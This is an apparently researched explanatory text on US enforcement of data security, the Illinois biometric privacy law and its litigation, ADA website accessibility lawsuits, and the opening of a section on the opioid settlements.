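The billing manager at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, and it exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. A security company found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, had the file delivered to the FTC. LabMD fought the resulting case. An administrative judge dismissed it, finding no likely harm to consumers, but the commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered the company, by then out of business, to set up the usual security program.

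The Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) threw out the FTC's order. The court assumed, without deciding, that negligent security could be an unfair practice, but it found that the order imposed an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" and so could not be enforced. The court reasoned that if the FTC accused LabMD of contempt for leaving out some security measure, the two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable program needed it. Because the order did not mention the measure, the judge would have no basis for choosing between them. If the judge required it anyway, the FTC could come back for more measures until the court was managing the company's computers.

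The court quoted and rejected the same clause that the FTC had used against BJ's and the states had used against TJX. The decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, which means many national companies could bring their challenges there. Still, Hartzog (2018), writing with Solove, called the ruling narrow and "far from crippling," and the ruling left the FTC free to write more specific orders.

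According to *The U.S. Federal Trade Commission Articulates a Strengthened Approach to Data Security* (Ponziani, 2020), seven FTC orders from 2019 departed from the standard language of the previous two decades and required safeguards that addressed each company's alleged failings. The agency acknowledged that it had been "mindful" of the LabMD decision. The orders also gave the FTC the power to re-approve assessors every two years and required senior officers to certify compliance annually (*New and improved FTC data security orders*, 2020). In 2021 the FTC made its Safeguards Rule more specific too, with requirements such as encryption and multi-factor login.

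The states had less to change because they had named specific controls since 2009. The Equifax decree, signed a year after the LabMD decision, keeps the old clause but adds about 27 paragraphs of requirements, several with deadlines in hours. Equifax is based in Georgia, so its lawyers probably had the decision in mind too.

### Companies that nobody sued

Law firms quickly turned the settlements into advice. An article on Mondaq (2005), a site that republishes law firms' writing, noted that the FTC had given other companies no general standard, but told readers that the Safeguards Rule was "a likely safe harbor." This overstated the law, since the rule protected no retailer from a suit. Corporate Counsel Business Journal presented the terms of the BJ's settlement to company lawyers in an article with an even less accurate title, *Effective Security Practices Now A National Requirement*.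 After the FTC changed its orders, Alston & Bird's *Cyber Alert* (2020) explained all seven new orders to clients.

Defendants have tried to keep settlement terms from becoming a general standard. In its decree, Equifax denied any intention to create a "legal or voluntary standard of care" and disputed that different practices would be unlawful. Such a clause makes it harder for a plaintiff to use the decree against Equifax, but it does little to stop a cautious lawyer at another company from treating the decree's list of required practices as a guide to what AGs expect.

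Contracts extended the terms to other companies more directly. Equifax had to require its vendors by contract to maintain appropriate safeguards and to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. A small software supplier could therefore be following terms that Equifax had negotiated with the states. Private rules also shaped settlements. Card networks already required merchants to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and the Target settlement turned compliance with it into a promise that AGs could enforce.

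Insurers also ask about security before they sell breach coverage, and a false answer can void the policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, for overstating how widely it used multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Insurers also have their own claims data, so it is hard to tell how much settlements have shaped their questionnaires.

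Some legislatures then gave companies a legal incentive to adopt a recognized standard. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company that suffers a breach has a defense against tort claims if its written security program reasonably conforms to a framework named in the law. These frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, and the international ISO 27000 series. The required scope of the program depends partly on the same test as in the Safeguards Rule.

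The Ohio law reduces the vagueness that troubled the court in LabMD, because a company can check its program against a published list. However, the company must prove that it conformed, and the defense does not cover a consumer protection suit by the attorney general. Utah and Iowa passed similar laws, while Connecticut's shields companies only from punitive damages. Colorado's 2024 AI law applied the same idea to NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

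### Better security or better paperwork

The best evidence of a benefit concerns the notification laws. Because states adopted them at different times, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states with and without a law between 2002 and 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. This modest gain may partly reflect victims protecting themselves after a warning rather than companies improving their security.

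The effect of settlements is harder to measure because nearly all the states sign at once, and a company that has just suffered a huge breach would probably spend more on security anyway. Outsiders also cannot read the most useful evidence. The attorneys general agreed to keep the assessors' reports on TJX, Target and Equifax confidential, as far as public records laws allow, because the reports could help attackers.

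Critics suspect that much of this work produces documents rather than security, and Facebook's experience supports them. Facebook had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012 that required assessments like those at BJ's. Its assessor, PwC, concluded that its privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, but during that period Facebook learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC later demanded access to assessors' working papers, which suggests that it also doubted these reports.

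A requirement to have a "reasonable" program is easier to satisfy on paper than a deadline for installing a patch. Equifax must record when it installed each critical patch and on which machines, and its assessor can check those records.

The threat of lawsuits can also make companies less willing to learn from a breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and breach investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often run the response to a breach to keep its findings confidential, and sometimes tell investigators not to write a report in case plaintiffs obtain it. The staff who repair the network may then never get a full written account of what went wrong.

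## The Illinois biometric privacy law and private lawsuits

Attorneys general enforced data security under a reasonableness standard that few statutes explained. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 instead sets a fairly exact rule for fingerprints and face scans, and the people whose data companies collect enforce it themselves, mostly through class actions.

The legislature passed the law soon after Pay By Touch, a company that let grocery shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and left its customers wondering who would get their prints. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025) by the ACLU of Illinois, which had led the campaign for the law.

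The Illinois *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) bars a private company from collecting a person's fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan, or scan of hand or face geometry until it has told them in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and has a signed release from them. Employers may make signing a condition of the job, so in practice the law gives many workers only a right to notice.

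The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company. It may not sell the data and generally needs consent to share them. The act does not cover ordinary photographs, patient data, government agencies and their contractors, or most financial institutions.

Any person "aggrieved" by a violation may sue. For each violation, a winning plaintiff may recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or actual losses if those are higher, plus lawyers' fees. Plaintiffs' lawyers took little notice until 2015, when they began suing Facebook and other technology companies over photo tagging. Suits against employers that used fingerprint time clocks soon followed and became most of the litigation.

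### No injury needed, and every scan counts

In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags amusement park north of Chicago on a school trip. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and he had to scan his thumb to activate it. According to the complaint, the park did not give the family written notice or ask for a release. His mother sued on his behalf but alleged no other harm from the scan.

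In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that a person could be "aggrieved," and so able to sue under the law, without showing actual injury. Illinois courts had for more than a century treated people as aggrieved when someone invaded their legal rights. The legislature had explicitly required actual damage in the state's consumer fraud act, but not in this law. Private suits were also the only means of enforcing it. The justices reasoned that the law could not prevent harm if people had to wait for an injury before suing, because nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. Six Flags later settled for $36 million.

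Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned a finger to open their pay stubs and computers. By her account, the company first asked for her consent in 2018, a decade after the act took effect. White Castle argued that her claim had arisen with the first scan in 2008 and that she had sued too late. To resolve this, the Illinois Supreme Court had to decide in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023) whether a company collects a fingerprint only at the first scan or at every scan.

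Four justices held that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission. They reasoned that the system has to capture the fingerprint again on each use to compare it with the stored copy, and that each transmission to an outside vendor is a disclosure. The three dissenters argued that White Castle already had the print after the first scan and that an employee can lose control of it only once.

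The ruling about deadlines also seemed to affect how much a company could owe. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for claims covering up to 9,500 current and former workers. The majority said that it had to follow the act's text, but that damages appeared to be discretionary and nothing in the act suggested an intent to ruin a business. It asked the legislature to clarify the law.

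The remark about discretion had immediate effects. In 2022, in the first jury trial under the act, the jury had found that the railroad BNSF violated the law 45,600 times, once per truck driver, and the judge had awarded $5,000 per violation, or $228 million in total. After *Cothron* he ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, a tiny fraction of the figure it had given the court.

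### The same workforce before and after 2024

The difference between the two ways of counting is easiest to see for an ordinary employer. Suppose 200 workers clock in and out with a finger, including at lunch, which makes four scans a day. They work 250 days a year, and the claims reach back five years, the limit that the Illinois Supreme Court set shortly before *Cothron*. With *n* workers, *s* scans a day, *d* days and *y* years, the number of violations is

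n × s × d × y = 200 × 4 × 250 × 5 = 1,000,000.

In August 2024 the legislature amended the act. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. In such cases, the number of violations equals the number of people whose identifiers the company collected.

| | Each scan counts | 2024 amendment |
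|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | $1 billion | $200,000 |
| Reckless or intentional ($5,000) | $5 billion | $1 million |

A similar clause covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. If courts allow one recovery for collecting a print and another for sending it to a payroll vendor, every figure in the table doubles. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a release, so an employer can collect consent on the time clock's screen.

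The legislature did not say whether the new limit covered lawsuits already under way, and billions of dollars depended on the answer. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the new limit to his case and limited him to a single recovery. The judges noted that the legislature had changed only the section on damages, and that Illinois law applies changes in remedies to pending cases.

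Clay and the other plaintiffs objected that the amendment removes the incentive to stop scanning workers without consent. They had a point, because once a company has scanned a worker without consent, scanning the same worker for another year does not increase the damages, though scanning each new hire does. The court answered that every change in damages alters incentives, and that altering incentives does not make it a change in people's underlying rights.

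Smith, Gambrell & Russell's briefing *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) puts the stakes for Illinois employers in the billions. But the Seventh Circuit's ruling does not bind Illinois state courts, and the state's supreme court had not decided the question when the firm wrote in April. Federal courts generally hear an individual's suit under state law only if more than $75,000 is in dispute, and the judges warned that their ruling might affect jurisdiction. A company that wins the argument in federal court could therefore end up back in state court, where the judge is free to disagree. Even so, Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers expect settlements to shrink.

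### Texas leaves it to the attorney general

Texas has had a similar law in its present form since 2009. A company must inform people and get their consent before it captures a biometric identifier for commercial use, but neither the notice nor the consent has to be in writing. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

For more than a decade, no Texas attorney general sued under the state's biometric privacy law. Then Ken Paxton sued Meta in February 2022 over Facebook's photo tagging, and Google that October. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Google settled for $1.375 billion in 2025, in a deal that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

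Illinois and Texas make a rough natural experiment, since they had similar rules for the same products and differed mainly in who could sue. Facebook's Illinois users settled their class action for $650 million, about $50 per resident. Meta's payment to Texas comes to roughly $45 per resident. On that one comparison, the attorney general recovered about as much per resident from the largest defendant as private lawyers did, but several years later. The Illinois money went to about 1.6 million users who filed claims, and the Texas money went to the state.

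The two states differ much more in which companies were sued. Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued restaurants, trucking companies, tanning salons and the makers of time clocks, while the Texas cases involved two of the richest companies in the world. A Texas warehouse that scanned its workers' hands without asking faced little risk of enforcement.

The comparison between Illinois and Texas has several limitations. Illinois went seven years with hardly any cases, so private enforcement was not automatic. Texas sued Meta about a year after a judge approved the Illinois settlement, which had shown that the legal theory worked and that the company would pay. Without that example, Texas might have sued much later or not at all. The statutes also differ in their consent rules and penalties, and one attorney general's priorities may explain the timing better than the statute does. The biggest problem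 is that companies often treated the two states together, so lawsuits in Illinois probably changed what Texans got.

### Products changed, and products withheld

Facebook's face recognition is the best example of the Illinois law's national effect, because users outside Illinois benefited even though the law gave them no rights. The software scanned users' photos and suggested whom to tag. The Illinois settlement required Facebook to turn the feature off for users who had not opted in. In November 2021, the company shut the system down and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

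It is uncertain how much the law contributed to Facebook's retreat from face recognition. Facebook cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It was also under a 2019 Federal Trade Commission order that required consent for new uses of face recognition, and it had withdrawn the feature in Europe years earlier under pressure from regulators there. In 2024, Meta announced that it would again use face recognition, in a test against scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces, but it left out Illinois and Texas.

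The earlier cost model considered selling one strict version or two versions, but a company can also sell nothing in the strict state. Illinois has about 4 percent of the country's population, so leaving it out often costs little. Suppose a feature earns $2 a year from each user. A 1-in-500 yearly chance of owing that user $1,000 has an expected cost of $2, which cancels the gain even before legal fees. For a minor feature, it may make sense for a company to withdraw from the state even when it believes it complies with the law.

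Sony kept its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes its owners' faces, off the Illinois market. Google's Nest cameras do not offer familiar-face alerts there. In 2018 Google blocked users in Illinois and Texas from an app feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. Texas did not sue anyone under its biometric privacy law until four years later, which suggests that even an unused law can have some deterrent effect. Amazon added face recognition to its Ring doorbells in late 2025, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which has its own ban.

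The third response, consent prompts, is the closest to what the legislature wanted. In May 2022 Meta switched off some face filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas, said the laws did not cover them, and planned to bring them back with an opt-in. Employers mostly handed out release forms. All of this can be legal and still leave practice uneven across the country.

### Clearview AI settles twice

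Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without permission and built a search engine that identifies strangers from a picture. The American Civil Liberties Union and several Illinois groups, including organizations that work with survivors of sexual violence, sued the company in state court in 2020. They asked for an injunction rather than damages.

The May 2022 settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its face database. It also bars Clearview from giving access to any government body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview had to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results and stop offering free trials to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge. The plaintiffs sued under one state's privacy law but negotiated a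 limit on sales that applies nationwide.

Clearview had already announced in 2020 that it would cancel its private customers' accounts, and its lawyers said the settlement required no material change to its business. Police outside Illinois and federal agencies can still use the database. But the settlement is binding, so a judge can punish Clearview if it abandons its 2020 promise for a better offer.

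A federal multidistrict litigation combined damages claims against Clearview from across the country into a nationwide class and four subclasses, for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. According to the University of Miami Law Review's *Take It at Face Value*, Clearview agreed in June 2024 to fund a settlement with a 23 percent stake in itself because it had little cash. The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's valuation then. By then the database held more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review. A judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

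The settlement would have given the victims a stake in Clearview, the company they were suing. They would have been due money if Clearview went public or was sold, and a court-appointed settlement master could instead demand cash equal to 17 percent of its revenue. Either way, they would have gained from its success. The settlement did not limit what Clearview could do with their faces. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia backed two class members who appealed. The states argued that a deal without an injunction was inherently unfair, and that Clearview should at least have to let everyone in the class opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

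Some class members told the trial judge that they would rather see Clearview go bankrupt, Biometric Update reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that litigation costs alone would probably bankrupt it. Bankruptcy would have left the class with nothing and might have given the database a new owner, much as Pay By Touch customers had feared.

The Seventh Circuit (2026) threw out the approval in July because of how the settlement was negotiated. The deal gave far more money to some class members than to others, and the nationwide class had no representatives separate from those of the state subclasses (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*). As a result, nobody had the job of arguing for people from states without strong privacy laws. The court did not adopt the states' objections, finding nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or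 with the lack of an injunction. The case is open again.

### Nuisance suits, or the only enforcement there is

Critics see the act mainly as a source of legal fees. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, cite it as a warning against letting private plaintiffs enforce AI laws. They count nine cases in the year before *Rosenbach* and 134 in the year after, and report that plaintiffs received $506 on average while the lawyers received $11.5 million. Both figures come from a study for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Goldberg and Hansen work for a law firm that filed a brief for retailers in *Rosenbach*.

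The fee comparison is misleading because it sets one class member's payment against the lawyers' total for a whole case. In the Facebook settlement, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent, which left more than $550 million for everything else. The complaint about small employers is stronger. A restaurant with 30 jobs and high turnover might employ 150 people over five years. After the amendment, it could still owe $150,000 plus the plaintiffs' legal fees for a missing form, even if no data leaked and every worker knew the clock read fingerprints. Insurers have also started to exclude these claims from business policies, after the Illinois Supreme Court required one to defend a tanning salon against such a claim in 2021.

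Goldberg and Hansen would leave enforcement to officials, who can warn a company before punishing it. They point out that California's attorney general said 75 percent of the businesses that got a notice under the state's privacy law came into compliance. That is a good record, but it depends on the attorney general sending notices.

Defenders reply that compliance costs little and that nothing else was making companies comply. The allegations against White Castle support them, since a large national employer apparently took ten years to ask for a signature. But this argument justifies the duty to ask better than it justifies the size of the penalty. A company that would ignore a possible $200,000 bill might well take notice of $1 billion. So would a company that had made an honest mistake, and both would feel pressure to settle before a judge had looked closely at the facts.

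### What counts as having someone's face

Now that the per-scan rule is gone, much of the litigation is about which products the act covers. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over an eyewear company's virtual try-on tool because the trial judge had dismissed it too early, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. The company had argued that the exemption for health care data applied. Union Pacific failed to win the exemption for government contractors, so potentially thousands of truck drivers can pursue a class action over its fingerprint scans, according to Bilyk (2026), *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*.

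Phones raise a harder problem, because the software that groups photos by face can run entirely on the user's device. In August the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung because its users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data (Law360, *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). Apple also says that face data from its Photos app stay on the device, but it still faces a class action after the same court refused to hear its appeal against class certification. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) puts the possible damages at up to $32.5 billion.

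That sum equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people. The amendment protects an employer that scans a few hundred workers many times, but it does much less for a company with millions of customers, even one that scans each customer only once.

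## Lawsuits over website accessibility

Unlike Illinois's fingerprint law, federal law sets no exact accessibility rule for the websites of private businesses and does not attach large damages to violations. Plaintiffs still file thousands of lawsuits a year over sites that people with disabilities cannot use.

Most of these suits rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. Title III of the act bars discrimination by "public accommodations," businesses open to the public such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The act predates public access to the web and does not mention websites. Many blind people shop online with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. They can get stuck if a product photo has no text description or the checkout button has no label.

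The Justice Department began work on web accessibility rules in 2010 and withdrew them in December 2017, for both private businesses and state and local governments (Department of Justice, 2017). WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, objected in *DOJ Withdraws ADA Rulemaking Process* that an inaccessible site could still count as discrimination even though nobody had defined "inaccessible."

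### An order and legal fees, but no damages

A private plaintiff who wins under Title III gets a court order to fix the problem but no damages, and the business pays the plaintiff's lawyer. Bagenstos (2006), in *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies*, argued that this limit causes the mass filing that business groups complain about.

Because plaintiffs can't recover damages, their lawyers depend on fee awards. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff gets no fees if the defendant fixes the problem voluntarily before a court acts. A business that gets a warning letter can comply and leave the lawyer unpaid, so lawyers sue without warning. The rules are also complicated, and learning them pays only if a lawyer files many similar cases. Businesses owe nothing for past violations, so they can wait to comply until somebody sues. Bagenstos was writing about ramps and doorways,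 but the same incentives apply to websites, and plaintiffs can find faulty websites from home.

Some state laws also allow plaintiffs to recover damages. California's civil rights law, the Unruh Act, provides at least $4,000 per violation, and New York's human rights law allows compensatory and punitive damages, according to AudioEye, an accessibility software company.

### Domino's and Winn-Dixie

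Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's because he could not order a pizza through its website or app. The company argued that it could not fairly be held liable while the government refused to say what an accessible website was. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019). It held that the ADA covered the site and app because they connected customers to physical restaurants. It also held that the lack of detailed regulations did not excuse Domino's, which had known since 1996 that its online services had to communicate effectively with disabled customers.

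In 2021 the trial judge ordered Domino's to make its website meet a private technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). He awarded Robles $4,000, treating the whole site as a "single overarching violation," according to the Southeast ADA Center's *Robles v. Domino's Pizza LLC*. Illinois's highest court, by contrast, later counted each fingerprint scan as a separate violation.

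Juan Carlos Gil, a legally blind customer, sued the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie in Florida. In 2017 a judge ordered the chain to meet the same guidelines, in an order lasting three years. In April 2021 the Eleventh Circuit reversed, holding that only physical places are public accommodations. That December it withdrew its opinion because the order had expired in 2020, leaving nothing to decide (Biddle, 2022, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates Opinion Holding that Websites Are Not ADA "Public Accommodations"*). After more than four years of litigation, Florida businesses still had no binding ruling on whether websites are public accommodations.

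The table draws on summaries by LexBlog and by Launey and Vu (2026), of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw.

| Federal appeals circuit | Does Title III cover a business website? |
|---|---|
| First, Seventh (includes Illinois) | Yes, even if the business has no physical location |
| Third, Sixth, Ninth (includes California) | Only if the site is connected to a physical location |
| Second (includes New York) | No appeals ruling; most trial judges say yes, even for online-only businesses |
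| Eleventh (includes Florida) | Open again since the court withdrew its 2021 "no" |

An online-only shop that sells nationwide may be violating federal law when a customer in Chicago visits its site but not when a customer in Los Angeles does.

### Where the suits go

Launey and Vu counted 814 federal lawsuits over website accessibility in 2017 and a peak of 3,255 in 2022. The 2025 count was 3,117, up 27 percent from 2024. New York, Florida and Illinois had 82 percent of the 2025 total. California's federal courts had four suits that year, down from 360 in 2021, because appeals courts there had made it nearly impossible to sue online-only businesses.

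Federal counts omit the many suits filed in state courts. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* counts 5,114 suits by including state cases from New York and California. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, reports a slight fall in federal filings while Seyfarth reports a rise, but their federal totals for 2025 are fairly close. By mid-June 2026, UsableNet's figures pointed to more than 6,000 suits for the year, according to Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026).

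Plaintiffs also move between courts. New York's federal judges began to demand more evidence that a plaintiff intended to use a site, and federal filings there fell from 2,560 in 2022 to 1,021 in 2025. But UsableNet's monthly figures for New York's federal and state courts together total 2,742 for 2025, so many plaintiffs probably went to state court instead.

Three law firms have filed more than 3,000, 2,700 and 2,600 federal website suits, according to Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026), which is over a third of the roughly 22,000 that Seyfarth has counted since 2017. One of their clients filed eight suits in one day. *Preserving Protections*, a report by Weil, a law firm that defends companies, calls the suits boilerplate and says they push small businesses into settling. Many probably are boilerplate, but nearly every commercial site has faults, so a lawyer can file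 a standard complaint against almost any of them and be right about the facts. Missouri, Utah and Georgia have passed laws against abusive filings, according to the accessibility company Level Access, so businesses have one more difference between states to track.

Most cases settle privately, so nobody can calculate a reliable average settlement. Lawyers commonly estimate between a few thousand dollars and the low tens of thousands. The company typically also promises to make its site meet the guidelines within a set time. In Equal Entry's *What an Economist Article Says About Website Accessibility and Lawsuits*, accessibility consultants say that some companies pay as little as they can and change nothing on their sites.

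A settlement binds only the customer who signs it, so anyone else who finds the same fault can still sue. In 2025, 1,427 accessibility suits were filed against companies that had already faced one, a number equal to 45 percent of federal filings.

### One standard, chosen without a rule

Courts disagree about who must have an accessible website, but nearly everyone defines accessibility by the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, publishes WCAG as a list of testable criteria at three levels (A, AA and AAA). At level AA, for instance, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, and people must be able to operate the site from a keyboard.

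No federal law requires private businesses to follow the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Government lawyers wrote the guidelines into settlements, including one with the tax preparer H&R Block in 2014, and the judges in the Winn-Dixie and Domino's cases ordered the companies to follow them. Plaintiffs now request version 2.1 at level AA more often than any other standard, according to UsableNet's *Digital Accessibility Lawsuits*. Guidelines written by a private group thus became the working rule, much as a clause from banking law spread through data breach settlements. WCAG is also far more precise than the "reasonable security" standard used in data breach cases.

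In 2024 the Justice Department adopted the same version and level for state and local governments, which fall under Title II of the ADA. Governments serving 50,000 or more people had until April 24, 2026, to comply. Four days before that deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to April 26, 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, such as water districts, now have until April 26, 2028.

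The department said it had overestimated governments' staffing and the available technology. It also objected that the standard's official web page links to explanatory material that can change at any time, and carries a banner calling the version outdated. Private plaintiffs also influenced the timing, because they can sue under Title II and the department therefore could not simply announce that it would hold off on enforcement. Disability groups replied that the department had already heard and rejected the cost objections in 2024. The department may still propose changes to the rule itself.

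### How many sites pass

The best-known measure of compliance is the WebAIM Million, an annual survey. WebAIM (2025) runs an automated tool on the loaded home pages of the million most popular websites and counts errors that very likely violate WCAG. In 2019, 97.8 percent of the pages had at least one such error. The figure fell to 94.8 percent in 2025 and rose to 95.9 percent in 2026, according to figures collected by Ott. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 between 2025 and 2026.

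In 2025, six simple faults made up 96 percent of the errors. Low-contrast text appeared on 79 percent of pages, images without text descriptions on 56 percent and unlabeled form fields on 48 percent.

The survey can understate or overstate how many websites are inaccessible. Common automated tools detect fewer than half of accessibility errors, according to HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built, so some pages that pass are still unusable. But one line of low-contrast text is enough to fail a page, and 23 percent of pages in 2025 had five errors or fewer. The survey covers only home pages, so it misses most checkout pages. It also includes many foreign sites that American lawsuits do not reach, and English-language pages averaged about 40 errors, fewer than the rest.

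Shopping sites averaged 71 accessibility errors in 2025, the most of any category, although online shops are the target of 70 percent of suits. This comparison cannot show what lawsuits achieve, because shopping sites also have long, crowded pages that are harder to make accessible. Comparisons of archived pages from five organizations that faced suits suggest that Southwest Airlines, Priceline and Atlanta's transit agency improved their sites afterward. The evidence is weaker for AOL and the jewelry chain Claire's.

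### Protection for $490 a year

Many businesses instead bought an overlay, a cheap software product that a site owner adds with a line of code and that tries to correct faults as each page loads. One seller, accessiBe, advertised that its product could make any business compliant within 48 hours for $490 a year, according to the law firm Fredrikson. The FTC found the claims misleading, and in 2025 it approved an order requiring accessiBe to pay $1 million and stop making such claims without evidence.

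BloomsyBox, an online florist, bought an accessibility overlay from UserWay in July 2023. That December, a blind customer who could not use the florist's site sued BloomsyBox. The florist has since sued UserWay, and in February 2026 a magistrate judge recommended letting its main claims proceed (LFLegal's *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025)).

UsableNet's monthly figures add up to 1,416 suits in 2025 against companies with accessibility overlays, about 28 percent of the total. Overlays clearly don't eliminate the risk of being sued, but it is impossible to say whether they raise or lower it without knowing how many comparable businesses use them. Studies summarized in *From Struggle to Success* (2026) found that overlays can also interfere with screen readers and hide faults without fixing them.

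Software that repairs the underlying code would be more useful. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) found that a language model given this task reduced violations overall but left many in place and introduced new ones, such as empty labels. Coding models are improving quickly, so this result may not hold for long.

### Agreeing on a standard and meeting it

Lawsuits settled which document to use. They did much less to make companies follow it, largely because paying is cheaper. UsableNet found that 36 percent of the 500 largest online retailers faced at least one suit in 2025. Suppose each suit costs a retailer $30,000, including its own lawyers. The expected cost is

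0.36 × $30,000 = $10,800 a year,

or somewhat more, since some retailers face several suits. That would not pay the salary of one accessibility specialist. A small shop that plaintiffs are unlikely to notice has even less reason to act.

Fixing a site is also a continuing expense, because each new video or pop-up can add a barrier. Minh Vu, a defense lawyer at Seyfarth, told Rosenthal (2026) in *Why Settling One ADA Claim Doesn't Prevent the Next*, "The website you had yesterday is probably not the website you have tomorrow." The Justice Department estimated that its web accessibility rule would cost state and local governments about $16.9 billion in the first year and $2 billion each year after that.

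A standard that requires every element of a page to be right is hard to meet even for a careful company. The average home page in 2026 had 1,437 elements, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026). If a company got each one right 99.9 percent of the time, and errors fell independently, the chance of a page with no errors would be

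0.999^1,437 ≈ 24 percent.

Real errors cluster because one bad template repeats the same fault, so the true chance would be higher. Shops often use templates made by someone else. Home pages built on the shop platforms Shopify and WooCommerce averaged 70 and 76 errors, respectively, in 2025, yet plaintiffs usually sue the shop rather than the company that wrote its software.

Following WCAG doesn't reliably protect companies, because it is not a safe harbor under Title III. A business may also meet the ADA's requirements in some other way. Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* argues that only a Justice Department rule or guidance could give companies certainty about the standard. Good records can still help, and Level Access reports that documented, continuing accessibility work helped one retailer win dismissal of a suit in 2026.

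Vu advises companies to start with the faults that automated scanners detect, because plaintiffs' firms use the same scanners to choose targets. This is sensible legal advice, but it leads companies to spend money on what a scanner can find, and a blind customer may still be unable to use a checkout that passes the scan. Equifax had an outside assessor, but in a typical website case the plaintiff's lawyer gets paid when the parties settle, and the next person to check the site may be another plaintiff.

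## The opioid settlements

After a company settles a website suit with one customer, other customers can still sue. Makers and sellers of opioid painkillers had the same problem on a much larger scale, because thousands of cities, counties, tribes and states were suing them. Their settlements therefore pay each state more if it gets its local governments to stop suing too.

Opioids are a family of addictive drugs that includes oxycodone and fentanyl. Doctors began prescribing them far more freely in the 1990s, after manufacturers played down the risk of addiction. Plaintiffs sued the manufacturers, the pharmacies and the wholesale distributors that supply pharmacies, alleging that about 350,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2016. Federal law requires distributors to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and the plaintiffs alleged that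 distributors had kept shipping huge quantities without reporting them.

### Counties against attorneys general

Local governments had seen the states spend much of the tobacco settlement money on things unrelated to smoking. In the opioid crisis, counties were paying for ambulances, jails and autopsies, so cities and counties hired their own lawyers and sued, mostly in federal court. In December 2017 a federal panel sent these cases, along with suits by Native American tribes, to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland. Most attorneys general sued in their own state courts, where Polster had no authority.

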